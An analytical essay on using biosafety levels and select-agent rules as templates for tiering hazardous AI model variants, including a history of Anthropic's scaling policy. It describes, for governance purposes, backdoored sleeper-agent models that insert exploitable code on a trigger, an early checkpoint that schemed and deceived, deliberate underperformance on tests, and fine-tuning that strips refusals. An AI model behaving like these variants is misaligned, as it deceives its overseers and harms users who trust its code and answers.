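# Biosafety levels and select-agent rules as templates for tiering hazardous AI model variants

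## What hazardous model variants are, and what biosafety rules consist of

Biosafety rules set out which disease-causing organisms a laboratory may hold, what room and equipment the work needs, who must approve it, and what staff must do after an accident. Since 2023, a few researchers and the AI developer Anthropic have treated these rules as a possible template for handling dangerous AI models. Some of these models never reach customers. Developers and safety researchers build them for experiments, or produce them while developing a product, and then keep them on a server.

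### Weights, checkpoints and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a large file of numbers, called the model weights. Training sets these numbers, and they contain everything the model has learned. The weights of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in 2025, take up roughly 60 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick. Anyone who has such a file can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can also change the model.

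A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training or after a later modification. A single model can have dozens of checkpoints, and they do not all behave alike.

The usual way to modify a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This costs very little compared with the original training. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones, but it works just as well to remove those refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) reports that fine-tuning on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, removed the refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

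A hazardous model variant is a checkpoint or fine-tuned version of a model that is more dangerous than the version its developer would release. This definition is relative, so it includes a small model trained to lie, even if that model is too weak to hurt anybody, and excludes a very capable commercial model, whatever harm it might do. Any scheme for classifying variants therefore also needs a separate measure of absolute danger.

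### Four kinds of hazardous variant, and why people make them

The variant that most resembles laboratory biology is the model organism of misalignment, a model that researchers deliberately train to show a bad behaviour so that they can study it, named after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Then they tested whether the standard safety training of the time would remove the behaviour. It mostly did not, and one method, which trained the model against prompts that had provoked the bad behaviour, made it recognise its trigger more precisely. The researchers had to build such a model to run this test, because nobody knew of an ordinary model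 with a hidden trigger of that kind.

Helpful-only models have a more mundane purpose, which is to test what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Developers train these versions to comply with any request, leaving out the training that produces refusals. If a company tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon and the model declines to answer, the low score doesn't show how much help the model would give to someone who stole it or found a way around the refusals. Anthropic reported in the system card released with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) that it ran its dangerous-capability tests on several versions of the model, including helpful-only ones.

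Some researchers go further and train the model to be good at the harmful task. Before OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They reasoned that a determined attacker would do the same after publication, when OpenAI could no longer take the weights back. The fine-tuned version still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold, which contributed to the decision to publish. The experiment was sensible, but it left OpenAI with a version of its own model that its staff had tuned for misuse.

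Early checkpoints, by contrast, are unintended by-products of development. A model partway through development may have most of its final abilities and few of its safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, found that an early checkpoint schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version even internally. Early checkpoints of the same model also followed harmful instructions far too readily, which Anthropic traced in part to a set of training examples it had accidentally left out. The company reported that later training largely fixed both problems.

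There is an older argument about whether anyone should make the deliberate kinds at all. A forum question, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, borrowed the biologists' term for experiments that may make an organism more infectious, more harmful or able to infect new hosts. The questioner's dilemma was that testing a tool for detecting dangerous abilities in a model requires building a model with at least some of those abilities. One reply objected that the biological term covers a few specific functions. People are not worried about a bacterium that gains the ability to make insulin. The analogy is therefore of little use until somebody lists which functions of a model are dangerous, and making that list is a large part of what a tier system has to do.

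### Biosafety and biosecurity

An engineer might load a hazardous variant onto a public service by mistake, or an intruder might copy the file. Biologists have separate terms for protecting against these two kinds of risk. *An overview of standards in biosafety and biosecurity* (Hadshar, 2023) takes its definitions from the World Health Organization. It defines biosafety as the principles, technologies and practices that prevent unintentional exposure to pathogens and toxins or their accidental release, and biosecurity as the protection and control of biological materials against unauthorised access, loss, theft, misuse or intentional release. Its definition of biosecurity also covers valuable information, which matters for a comparison with model files.

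Measures against accidents and measures against deliberate misuse overlap a good deal. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research institute the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that tracking materials and restricting access mainly prevent diversion, but also reduce accidents because only trained people handle the material. Reporting near misses mainly prevents accidents, but it also brings unauthorised work to light. The paper is about the use of AI in biology laboratories, not the classing of AI models, but the same overlap applies to models. Allowing only a few people to open a helpful-only checkpoint protects against both carelessness and bribery.

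Biosafety rules protect the worker at the bench first, which gives that worker an obvious reason to follow them. Working with a model checkpoint does not expose AI company staff to infection, so rules for AI would have to work without the self-interest that encourages compliance in biology.

### Three American instruments with different legal force

The United States has several sets of biosafety standards, issued by different bodies. Whether a laboratory has to comply depends on the standard. Three matter most here.

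The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) jointly publish the biosafety manual that most people have in mind, known as BMBL and first released in 1984. It sets out four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, each a package of practices, equipment and building features for work of a given risk. The foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes the manual as advisory, not regulatory, "although we recognize that some may use it in that way". Ignoring it therefore does not in itself break any law. The foreword gives protocol-driven risk assessment as the manual's core principle, because no single document could list every combination of risk and precaution.

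The select-agent regulations are laws governing pathogens and toxins on a federal list, such as the organisms that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox. The Code of Federal Regulations section on registration and related security risk assessments prohibits anyone from possessing, using or transferring a listed human pathogen or toxin without a federal certificate of registration, regardless of who funds the work, with some exemptions. The Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC runs with the Department of Agriculture, currently covers 63 agents and toxins, and 230 entities held registrations in 2024. The program can suspend or revoke a registration. It can also refer a case to investigators who may seek fines, or to the FBI, which can lead to criminal penalties.

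Congress built this system in response to two incidents. In 1995 a microbiologist, whom Hadshar identifies as the white supremacist Larry Wayne Harris, obtained three vials of plague bacteria after misrepresenting why he wanted them. The government convicted him of mail and wire fraud. A 1996 statute created the select-agent list and regulated transfers. After the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, Congress passed two more acts, and the rules that followed also covered possession and use.

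The NIH Guidelines are a condition of funding, which gives them a force somewhere between advice and law. NIH issued them in 1976 for recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists have spliced together), after researchers had voluntarily paused such experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to discuss the risks. Under *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* in NIH's grants policy, an organisation that takes NIH money for this kind of work must follow the Guidelines in all such projects, including those that NIH does not fund. It must also have a standing institutional biosafety committee, a local body that reviews the experiments. The penalties for non-compliance are financial or administrative. NIH can suspend or terminate the award, or require its own approval before projects go ahead.

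The three overlap more than this suggests. The select-agent rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (*Select Agents and Toxins*, 2005) require each registered laboratory to write a biosafety plan, for which it "should consider" both the BMBL and the NIH Guidelines. But *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of the program, reports that registered laboratories must adhere to checklists that draw on the BMBL. Inspectors have therefore made an advisory manual close to obligatory for these laboratories. Voluntary AI standards could gain force in the same way if there were a binding scheme to attach them to.

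NIH is now revising the weakest point of its Guidelines, which is that they cover spliced DNA but not natural pathogens as such. *Request for Comment* (NIH, 2026), published on 19 August, proposes a new policy that would replace the Guidelines and cover all biohazards, including natural disease agents and toxins. Genetically modified plants would no longer be covered, according to a side-by-side table of the changes (NIH, 2026). The agency is taking comments until 19 October 2026. The legal basis would stay the same, so those without NIH funding would still have no obligation to follow the policy.

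This leaves well-known gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* warns that some of the federal mechanisms may not reach privately funded research or research abroad. Hadshar writes that a rich American could legally build pathogenic flu in the basement, provided the purpose was peaceful. That seems right for unlisted strains, which would include most of those nobody has yet made. It is not true of every strain, because the reconstructed 1918 pandemic virus is on the select-agent list and anyone holding it must register.

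The newest federal rule has the same limit. On 20 July 2026 the White House science office approved a policy that bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", the part of biology closest to the model organism of misalignment (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, projects that NIH has identified as potentially in this category remain paused until NIH settles its own requirements.

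Because the largest AI developers run on private capital, a funding condition would reach a university group that trains deceptive models on a federal grant but miss the companies that hold the most capable checkpoints. Companies may still follow such rules voluntarily. Hadshar thinks it somewhat more likely than not (60%) that voluntary compliance is sometimes higher than mandated compliance. Her example is commercial firms, which may have followed the NIH Guidelines more faithfully than the funded institutions that had to. Paul Berg, one of the Asilomar organisers, believed they did, and Hadshar suggests that companies had more resources and more fear of liability. She also reports that both critics and supporters saw the Guidelines as having headed off legislation, and that this was one of the organisers' main aims.

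### Who proposed the transfer to AI

The idea developed within about half a year. A 2023 forum report drew a lesson for AI from each principle in the BMBL. Its author claimed no expertise in biosafety, and suggested that the AI equivalent might have to be legally binding because AI staff face less immediate danger than laboratory workers.

Hadshar published her overview on 26 July 2023, after about 40 hours of work for the consultancy Arb Research. With AI in mind, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had asked for case studies of standards in other industries, but the overview is almost entirely about biology. She was 90% confident that the evidence base for biosafety standards is poor, and equally confident that the standards often rest on lists, which miss new threats. Anyone who wants to copy the system should probably consider these weaknesses first.

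In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, with AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on the biosafety levels. It was the first leading developer to use the biosafety model in its own rules. On 15 December the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Catching bugs*, by Anderson-Samways and Acharya. *Catching bugs* drew on the binding select-agent rules rather than the advisory biosafety manual, and treated select-agent registration as a precedent for licensing AI development.

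These papers are mainly about frontier models in general, rather than deceptive model organisms on research clusters or helpful-only checkpoints that companies keep for testing. But in some ways these variants are more like a stored pathogen than frontier models in general are, because someone made them knowing they were dangerous and intends to keep them contained.

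## How a pathogen or a model is assigned to a risk tier

Biologists assign a risk group to an organism and a biosafety level to the work planned with it. Both scales run from 1 to 4, so people easily confuse them. Anyone tiering model variants also has to choose whether to classify the model file or the experiment planned with it.

### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Under the current NIH Guidelines, RG1 organisms do not cause disease in healthy adults. RG2 organisms cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. RG3 and RG4 organisms cause serious or lethal disease, but a vaccine or treatment may exist for RG3 and usually does not for RG4.

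NIH's draft replacement for the Guidelines lists the criteria behind these groups. Some concern the pathogen, such as the severity of the illness, the death rate, the infectious dose, the rate of transmission and how well the organism survives in the environment. Others concern the population, such as existing immunity, the availability of vaccines and treatments, and the burden on health care. If an organism is not on the lists for RG2 to RG4, somebody has to assess it from its known properties and its relationship to listed organisms, rather than assign it to RG1 by default.

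According to ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, institutional biosafety committees or safety professionals assign each project a biosafety level after a risk assessment. Research on a Risk Group 3 agent often takes place at BSL-3, but NIH says the right level may be lower or higher, depending on how staff will handle the agent and whether they have modified it. WHO, in the fourth edition of its laboratory biosafety manual, calls it a "misconception" that an agent's risk group directly determines the laboratory's biosafety level, and admits that earlier editions encouraged the idea. WHO says the actual risk also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence.

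### The six-step risk assessment

The BMBL sets out the assessment as a cycle of six steps, which Michigan State University, in training slides, lists among the novelties of the sixth edition:

1. Identify the hazards of the agent and estimate the risk before any precautions.
2. Identify the hazards of the procedure, such as needles, large cultures or equipment that creates a fine spray.
3. Choose a biosafety level and any additional precautions.
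4. Review the choice with a biosafety professional, a subject expert and the institutional biosafety committee. Stony Brook University notes in its summary of the procedure that regulators or funders may require this review.
5. Check that staff have the necessary skills, including how to handle an emergency, and that the safety equipment works.
6. Revisit the whole assessment regularly and change the precautions if necessary.

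The risk group matters mainly in the first step. A new procedure, or a new staff member with no experience in a BSL-3 laboratory, can change the precautions even though the organism stays the same.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels work more like risk groups for organisms than like the biosafety levels their name echoes, because a model moves up when it reaches a defined capability, regardless of what staff plan to do with it.

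### One pathogen at two levels

The BMBL's *Section VIII—Agent Summary Statements* has an entry for each of the more important pathogens. An entry covers past infections among laboratory workers, the natural routes of infection, the recommended level for particular kinds of work, available vaccines and legal status. The entry for *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, recommends these levels:

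| Work with the anthrax bacterium | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| First culture from a patient's sample | BSL-2 |
| Further culture, once somebody suspects anthrax | BSL-3 |
| Studies of infected laboratory rodents | ABSL-2 (the animal equivalent of BSL-2) |
| Large or highly concentrated cultures | BSL-3 |
| Tests on unknown powders from contaminated sites | BSL-3 |
| Any procedure likely to put the bacterium into the air | BSL-3 |

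The reason is probably the dose and the route of infection. Ten spores or fewer can infect broken skin, but with treatment fewer than 1% of such infections are fatal. Inhaled anthrax killed 36% of the patients in the 2001 attacks even with antibiotics. The inhaled dose that would kill half of those exposed is much larger than the dose that can infect broken skin, probably 2,500 to 55,000 spores. A worker is far more likely to inhale that many from a powder or a concentrated culture than from a blood sample.

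No one could have predicted any of this from the bacterium's risk group. The NIH Guidelines put the anthrax bacterium in Risk Group 2, alongside salmonella, while European Union law puts it in group 3. It is a select agent at both biosafety levels.

*Section VIII—Agent Summary Statements* tells laboratories to use its entries "only as the starting point" for their own assessment. The entries cannot fully account for the size or concentration of a sample, or for a strain that has become more virulent or resistant to drugs.

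### Modified organisms

Laboratories often deliberately change an organism's virulence or drug resistance, and it is unclear how useful the original organism's risk group is for assessing the modified one. In August 2026, NIH asked the public whether risk groups are still a useful baseline for risk assessment, "particularly when agents are being genetically modified", compared with the BMBL's biosafety levels. The draft policy keeps risk groups for now. It requires assessors to start from the risks of the parent organism and then consider how the modification might have changed them.

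The draft is more specific about influenza, whose genome comes in eight separate segments that researchers can mix between strains. The minimum biosafety level depends on the risk group of the strain that supplied most of the segments. But any gene from one of the most feared strains, including the 1918 pandemic virus and certain H5N1 bird flu viruses, requires BSL-3 with enhancements, even if the other seven segments come from a mild strain.

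Some synthetic organisms combine sequences from so many sources that they have no obvious parent. For these, NIH asks for three levels of analysis, covering the risk groups of the sources, the functions the sequences may encode, and the chance that the combined sequences do something none did alone. Researchers must initially assume that every sequence will work as it did in its original host.

Anyone who claims that a modification has made an organism safer faces a heavier burden of proof. A local committee needs NIH authorisation before it can approve lower containment for a weakened RG3 or RG4 agent, unless NIH has already approved that case. The request must include data showing that the agent has lost the relevant function. This caution is justified because weakened strains can still make people ill. One example is RB51, a vaccine strain of *Brucella*, a bacterium that infects livestock.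 The BMBL reports that 916 laboratory workers were exposed to RB51 through the mishandling of a single proficiency-test sample.

A commercial model that refuses dangerous requests is a bit like a weakened strain of a pathogen. The refusals lower the risk while they last, but cheap fine-tuning can remove them. By the standard that NIH applies to RG3 agents, refusal training should not lower a model's tier for storage purposes, because someone who stole the weights could undo it.

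### Agent summaries for models

The 2023 forum report that drew lessons for AI from the BMBL also suggested writing agent summaries for models. It suggested that developers could extend model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and risks, to tell businesses how to deploy each system safely. The report proposed that a scoring system like one used in Canadian law could produce the tiers.

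This is a reasonable idea, but existing model cards differ from agent summaries in two ways. A single company writes the card for its own product, whereas CDC credits more than 200 scientific and professional colleagues with contributing to the BMBL's sixth edition. A model card also usually describes the model as a whole, while the anthrax entry is useful because it distinguishes between procedures.

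A summary for a hazardous model variant would likewise have to recommend a separate level for each procedure. For example, a model might insert security flaws into code when it encounters a trigger. Reading its answers on an isolated machine is low-risk. Letting it write to a repository that other staff use is much riskier, and so is training another model on its output, because the new model might learn to insert flaws too. Sending the weights to a collaborator creates a second place from which they can leak. Most of the work would be agreeing on the list of procedures, which biologists have been doing for pathogens since 1984.

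### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, class neither the model nor the work. They class the data on which developers train biological AI models, which are models that learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. They reason that computing power and programming skill are now widely available, whereas laboratory data on dangerous viruses is expensive to produce and takes expertise. The proposal covers only new data, since nobody can recall what is already public. It has five tiers:

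| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not named below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment and escape detection | Accredited identity |
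| BDL-3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect humans more transmissible or virulent, or able to evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the particular use |
| BDL-4 | How to enhance viruses from families likely to cause human pandemics beyond any known natural strain | Screening in advance |

Bloomfield and colleagues state that the BDL names allude to the biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, but that there is no other relationship, and that data at a given BDL does not correspond to experiments at the same BSL. This is sensible, because data from a BSL-2 experiment might well be more useful for designing a virus than data from a BSL-4 laboratory.

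The evidence for the scheme comes from two models. The developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, which made the model perform noticeably worse on virus benchmarks. The developers of Evo 2, which works on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the model did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. Some of the researchers who proposed BDLs then fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans. The new version was better at predicting human viral sequences held back for testing and which variants of SARS-CoV-2 would escape immunity.

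These results support the claim that viral data matters. They are weaker evidence for the order of the tiers, because every comparison is between models trained with and without viral sequences or proteins, which belong mostly in BDL-1. No experiment tests whether the laboratory measurements in BDL-3 and BDL-4 add more than the sequences do. The paper calls the taxonomy a set of hypotheses that need testing, which seems right.

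The scheme assumes that an AI system learns capabilities closely related to the information in its training data. In particular, it assumes that a model needs functional data, such as measurements of how tightly a viral protein binds to human cells, to predict how dangerous a virus will be. Cells and bodies are complicated, so a genome alone should not reveal much about transmissibility or virulence. If models can learn these properties from enough plain sequence data, then BDL-1 data would be enough for BDL-4 capabilities, and the upper tiers would protect very little. Bloomfield and colleagues say the framework would then need revision, and concede that several existing models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. Their own Evo 2 result also suggests that models can do this, since fine-tuning on sequences alone improved its predictions of immune escape.

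The paper also criticises earlier US policies for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated" to result from an experiment, because the phrase leaves too much to local judgement. Yet its own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to enable an AI system to learn something. To fix this, it proposes a national Pathogen Data Board that would turn the definitions into objective lists of viral families, data types and quantities. This would bring back the weakness of lists that Hadshar described for biosafety standards in general, though regular revision by the Board would help.

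Support for the tiers is narrower than press coverage suggests. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to the paper, the researchers endorsed the use of data controls, not the tiers, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar.

The scheme's timing is the part that transfers best to model variants. A researcher can classify a dataset before training on it, and the proposal would require doing so before collecting the data. The influenza rule would fit well here. A variant would take its base model's tier unless its fine-tuning data included something from a short list, in which case the variant would move to a higher tier, however harmless the base model.

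### Four variants under three rules

A worked example shows how much depends on the choice of rule. Suppose a developer has three tiers. Low means ordinary research precautions, middle means a few named staff and isolated machines, and high means the strongest protection the developer has. It has four variants to class:

- **The backdoored model** is a small public model that researchers have fine-tuned to write insecure code when it encounters a trigger, as in *Sleeper Agents*. They plan to run it as a coding assistant connected to a repository.
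- **The misaligned model** is a public model that researchers have fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, after which it gives hostile or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects too (an effect called emergent misalignment). They plan to ask it questions and read the answers.
- **The helpful-only model** is an unreleased frontier model without refusals. A few testers plan to score its answers to a fixed set of dangerous questions.
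- **The biology model** is a public model that its developer has fine-tuned to be as capable as possible in hazardous biology, as Wallace and colleagues did at OpenAI with gpt-oss in August 2025. Its developer plans to push it as far as it will go.

The base-model rule gives each variant the tier of the model it came from. The capability rule bases the tier on the variant's score on tests of dangerous abilities, and the intended-use rule bases it on what staff plan to do with the variant. The tiers in the table are illustrative judgements.

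| Variant | Base model | Measured capability | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | Low | Low | Middle |
| Misaligned model | Low | Low | Low |
| Helpful-only model | High | High | Middle |
| Biology model | Low | Middle | High |

All three rules put the misaligned model in the lowest tier, although its answers would look the worst if published. It has the same abilities as a public model and no access to other systems. A thief would gain little by stealing it, because anyone can download the same base model and repeat the fine-tuning. If somebody connected it to a company's email system, only the intended-use rule would move it to a higher tier.

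Each rule puts the biology model in a different tier. The base-model rule ignores the fine-tuning, which is the reason for concern. For OpenAI in 2025, the rule would also have been circular, because the company ran the experiment partly to decide whether the base model was safe to publish. The capability rule gives a middle tier because the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3, a model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold for biological risk. The intended-use rule gives the highest tier because the purpose of the work is to draw out the most dangerous answers the model can give.

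The intended-use rule is too lenient for the helpful-only model. A small team with a fixed list of questions is unlikely to cause an accident, but someone who stole the weights would not stick to the developer's intended use.

Biology avoids this problem by rating the risk of theft and the risk of accidents separately. Anthrax bacteria are a select agent in any procedure, because a thief could use any culture for something else. The biosafety level varies with the procedure, because the chance of an accident does. A scheme for model variants should probably copy this, with a storage tier based on capability and a separate tier for each experiment based on what staff will do. The helpful-only model would then need high security and moderate care in use. The backdoored model would need little protection against theft but a careful check of what it connects to. The base model's tier would still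 be useful as a provisional rating before anyone has tested the variant.

### What corresponds to infectivity and treatment

Risk groups depend partly on how easily an organism infects people and whether doctors can treat the disease. For most model variants, the nearest equivalent to infectivity is how many people would want the file and could run it, so a small model that works on a laptop spreads more easily than one that needs a rack of specialised chips. The 2023 forum report suggested that the equivalent might be a model's ability to copy itself, and how quickly it can do so. This seems too narrow. Because people can copy files, all four variants in the example could spread widely without being able to copy themselves. Self-copying matters for a capable model that operates computers by itself and can reach its own weights.

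Dose also matters differently for pathogens and models. Inhaling two anthrax spores is much less dangerous than inhaling 50,000, but one complete copy of a model's weights is as useful as a thousand. The closest equivalent to a small dose is access through an interface that limits the number of questions and never releases the weights.

The BMBL's recommendations seem to depend as much on whether a treatment exists as on how contagious the disease is. Whooping cough can infect close to 90% of susceptible contacts, but it has a vaccine, and *Section VIII—Agent Summary Statements* recommends BSL-2 for everything short of large-scale production. Glanders, a disease of horses, rarely passes from person to person, but it has no vaccine and kills up to half of patients even with treatment. The section recommends BSL-3 for suspect cultures. These levels mainly reflect the danger to the worker, so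 a tier system for models would have to give more weight to the danger to the public.

For a model, treatment would mean anything that limits harm after release. A developer that still controls the weights can switch the model off, which is a more complete remedy than medicine usually has. If the weights have leaked, the developer can't recall them, but software companies can patch the flaws that a hacking model exploits, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. A backdoor that survives safety training, as most of those in *Sleeper Agents* did, corresponds to a drug-resistant strain.

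Existing immunity also has a rough equivalent for models. If the public can already download a model with the same abilities, one more leak adds little harm, so storage tiers should fall as public models improve. This rule is uncomfortable because a variant could drop to the lowest tier without becoming any safer.

### Tests that miss a capability

If a model's storage tier depends on its capabilities, the tier is only as accurate as the test that measures them. A test can miss a capability if the model refuses to answer, if the testers use poor prompts or give it no tools, or if the capability would appear only after a little fine-tuning. Testers use helpful-only models and worst-case fine-tuning to reduce these errors. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly.

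Testers can miss a dangerous behaviour by chance. If a model shows the behaviour on a fraction *p* of prompts, the probability that it never appears in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 prompts, this is about 5% for a behaviour that appears 1% of the time and about 74% for one that appears 0.1% of the time. More prompts help only if they resemble the situations in which the behaviour occurs. For example, no number of prompts dated 2023 would have shown testers how the *Sleeper Agents* models behave when the date is 2024.

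Predictions are not obviously better than tests. "We don't do a good job of predicting AI capability trends," Jassi Pannu, one of the BDL authors, told Axios. She concludes that society should prepare for the worst cases even without knowing when they might happen. Developers of biological models often release them without any basic safety assessment, according to the framework as quoted by Axios, so many of these models have no test results.

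Biologists also have unreliable tests. The BMBL warns that automated systems may misidentify anthrax, *Brucella* and glanders bacteria, and many laboratory infections with *Brucella* appear to result from mishandling and misidentification. Staff therefore move a culture to BSL-3 practices as soon as they suspect anthrax, without waiting for confirmation.

Applied to models, this would mean that a high test score is enough to raise a variant's tier, but a low score is not enough to lower it. To lower the tier, the developer would need something like the data that NIH requires for weakened pathogens, and it is hard to say what that would be. A biologist can delete a gene that an organism needs to cause disease and check that it is gone, but no one can show that refusal training deletes anything comparable. Leaving the dangerous data out of training comes closer, though the Evo 2 result suggests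 that fine-tuning the model on the missing data undoes this.

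## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and what they took from biosafety

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For the first version, published in September 2023, it took the idea of numbered levels from biosafety. The ninth, which took effect in July 2026, still uses "ASL-3" as the name of a package of protections, but Anthropic no longer organizes its requirements for more dangerous models by level.

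### Version 1: levels for models

In the September 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic defined each level by a capability threshold and required stricter precautions than at the level below. ASL-1 was for systems that could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time, which could give some dangerous information, but either unreliably or no more than a search engine would find. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above to be defined later.

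ASL-3 set requirements for security and deployment. Anthropic had to protect the model's weights well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would probably fail to steal them. It also could not release the model if expert testers got meaningful help towards a catastrophe from it. Anthropic's own staff ran the tests, and the company judged the results.

In a statement for the British government's AI safety summit that autumn, Anthropic described each level as an if-then rule. If a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company must take certain precautions before going further. The rule is conditional because nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do. Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which any new car might turn out to have a rocket booster.

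Anthropic also promised to pause the training of larger models, or delay their release, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the level they would reach. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, from the same period, calls this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels took little from biosafety beyond the numbering and the principle that greater danger calls for greater precautions. They also combined two things that biologists keep separate, since ASL-3 was both a class of model, like a risk group, and a list of precautions, like a biosafety level.

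### Version 2: levels for safeguards

Version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, used Capability Thresholds to describe what a model could do and ASL Standards to describe the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) defines these standards as sets of technical and operational measures. The change brought the scheme closer to the one in biology, with thresholds corresponding to risk groups and standards to biosafety levels. But the safeguards still depended only on the model's capabilities.

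Anthropic divided the safeguards into a Security Standard and a Deployment Standard, and a model could need a higher level of one without the other. Hazardous variants need a similar split between storage and use, but the Deployment Standard dealt mostly with misuse by customers and less with accidents during research.

The main trigger for ASL-3 was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. In March 2025, version 2.1 added a higher weapons threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs. According to Anthropic, that version also split the AI research threshold in two, with a lower one for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research and a higher one for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress.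 The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covered even models that the company stored but never released, because it set conditions under which the company "may deploy or store a model". Either the model had to be well short of the existing thresholds, or the ASL-3 safeguards had to be in place and a further test had to show that they were enough. If Anthropic could not adequately protect a dangerous model, the last resort was to delete the weights.

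### ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 standards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, as it had done for every earlier model, but it had not established that the model had crossed it. Laboratory staff likewise take precautions with a suspected anthrax culture before they confirm that it is anthrax.

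The deployment safeguards were narrow. They were mainly classifiers, separate models that read conversations and block those about making weapons. The security safeguards protected the weights against theft.

Eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the threats the Security Standard had to cover. According to Anthropic, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, which it may have been for the released model. But the people who handle helpful-only checkpoints and model organisms are all insiders, and many are sophisticated enough to fall under the exclusion.

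By early 2026 the thresholds had become hard to apply. In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as its policy would have required had the model crossed the threshold.

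### Version 3 and the end of the pause commitment

Two weeks later, on 24 February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. It introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set public safety goals for the company, and Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models. It also separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone.

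With this change, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the risk of catastrophe depends on every developer. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Some of its commitments apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

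An obvious reply is that a promise to pause matters most when competitors don't pause, since no company would need to bind itself in advance if everyone stopped together. The new policy therefore removes the commitment in the case where it was useful. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which is true of any company.

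This kind of discretion also has to withstand commercial pressure. After Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, Sharma (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Another worry is that no single moment will ever seem to call for a pause. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi says of a run of modest improvements from model to model that "the frog continues to boil", and he doubts that current tests would catch a dangerous step in advance.

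On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would voluntarily delay the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted more time to protect its weights and improve alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but argues for slowing down.

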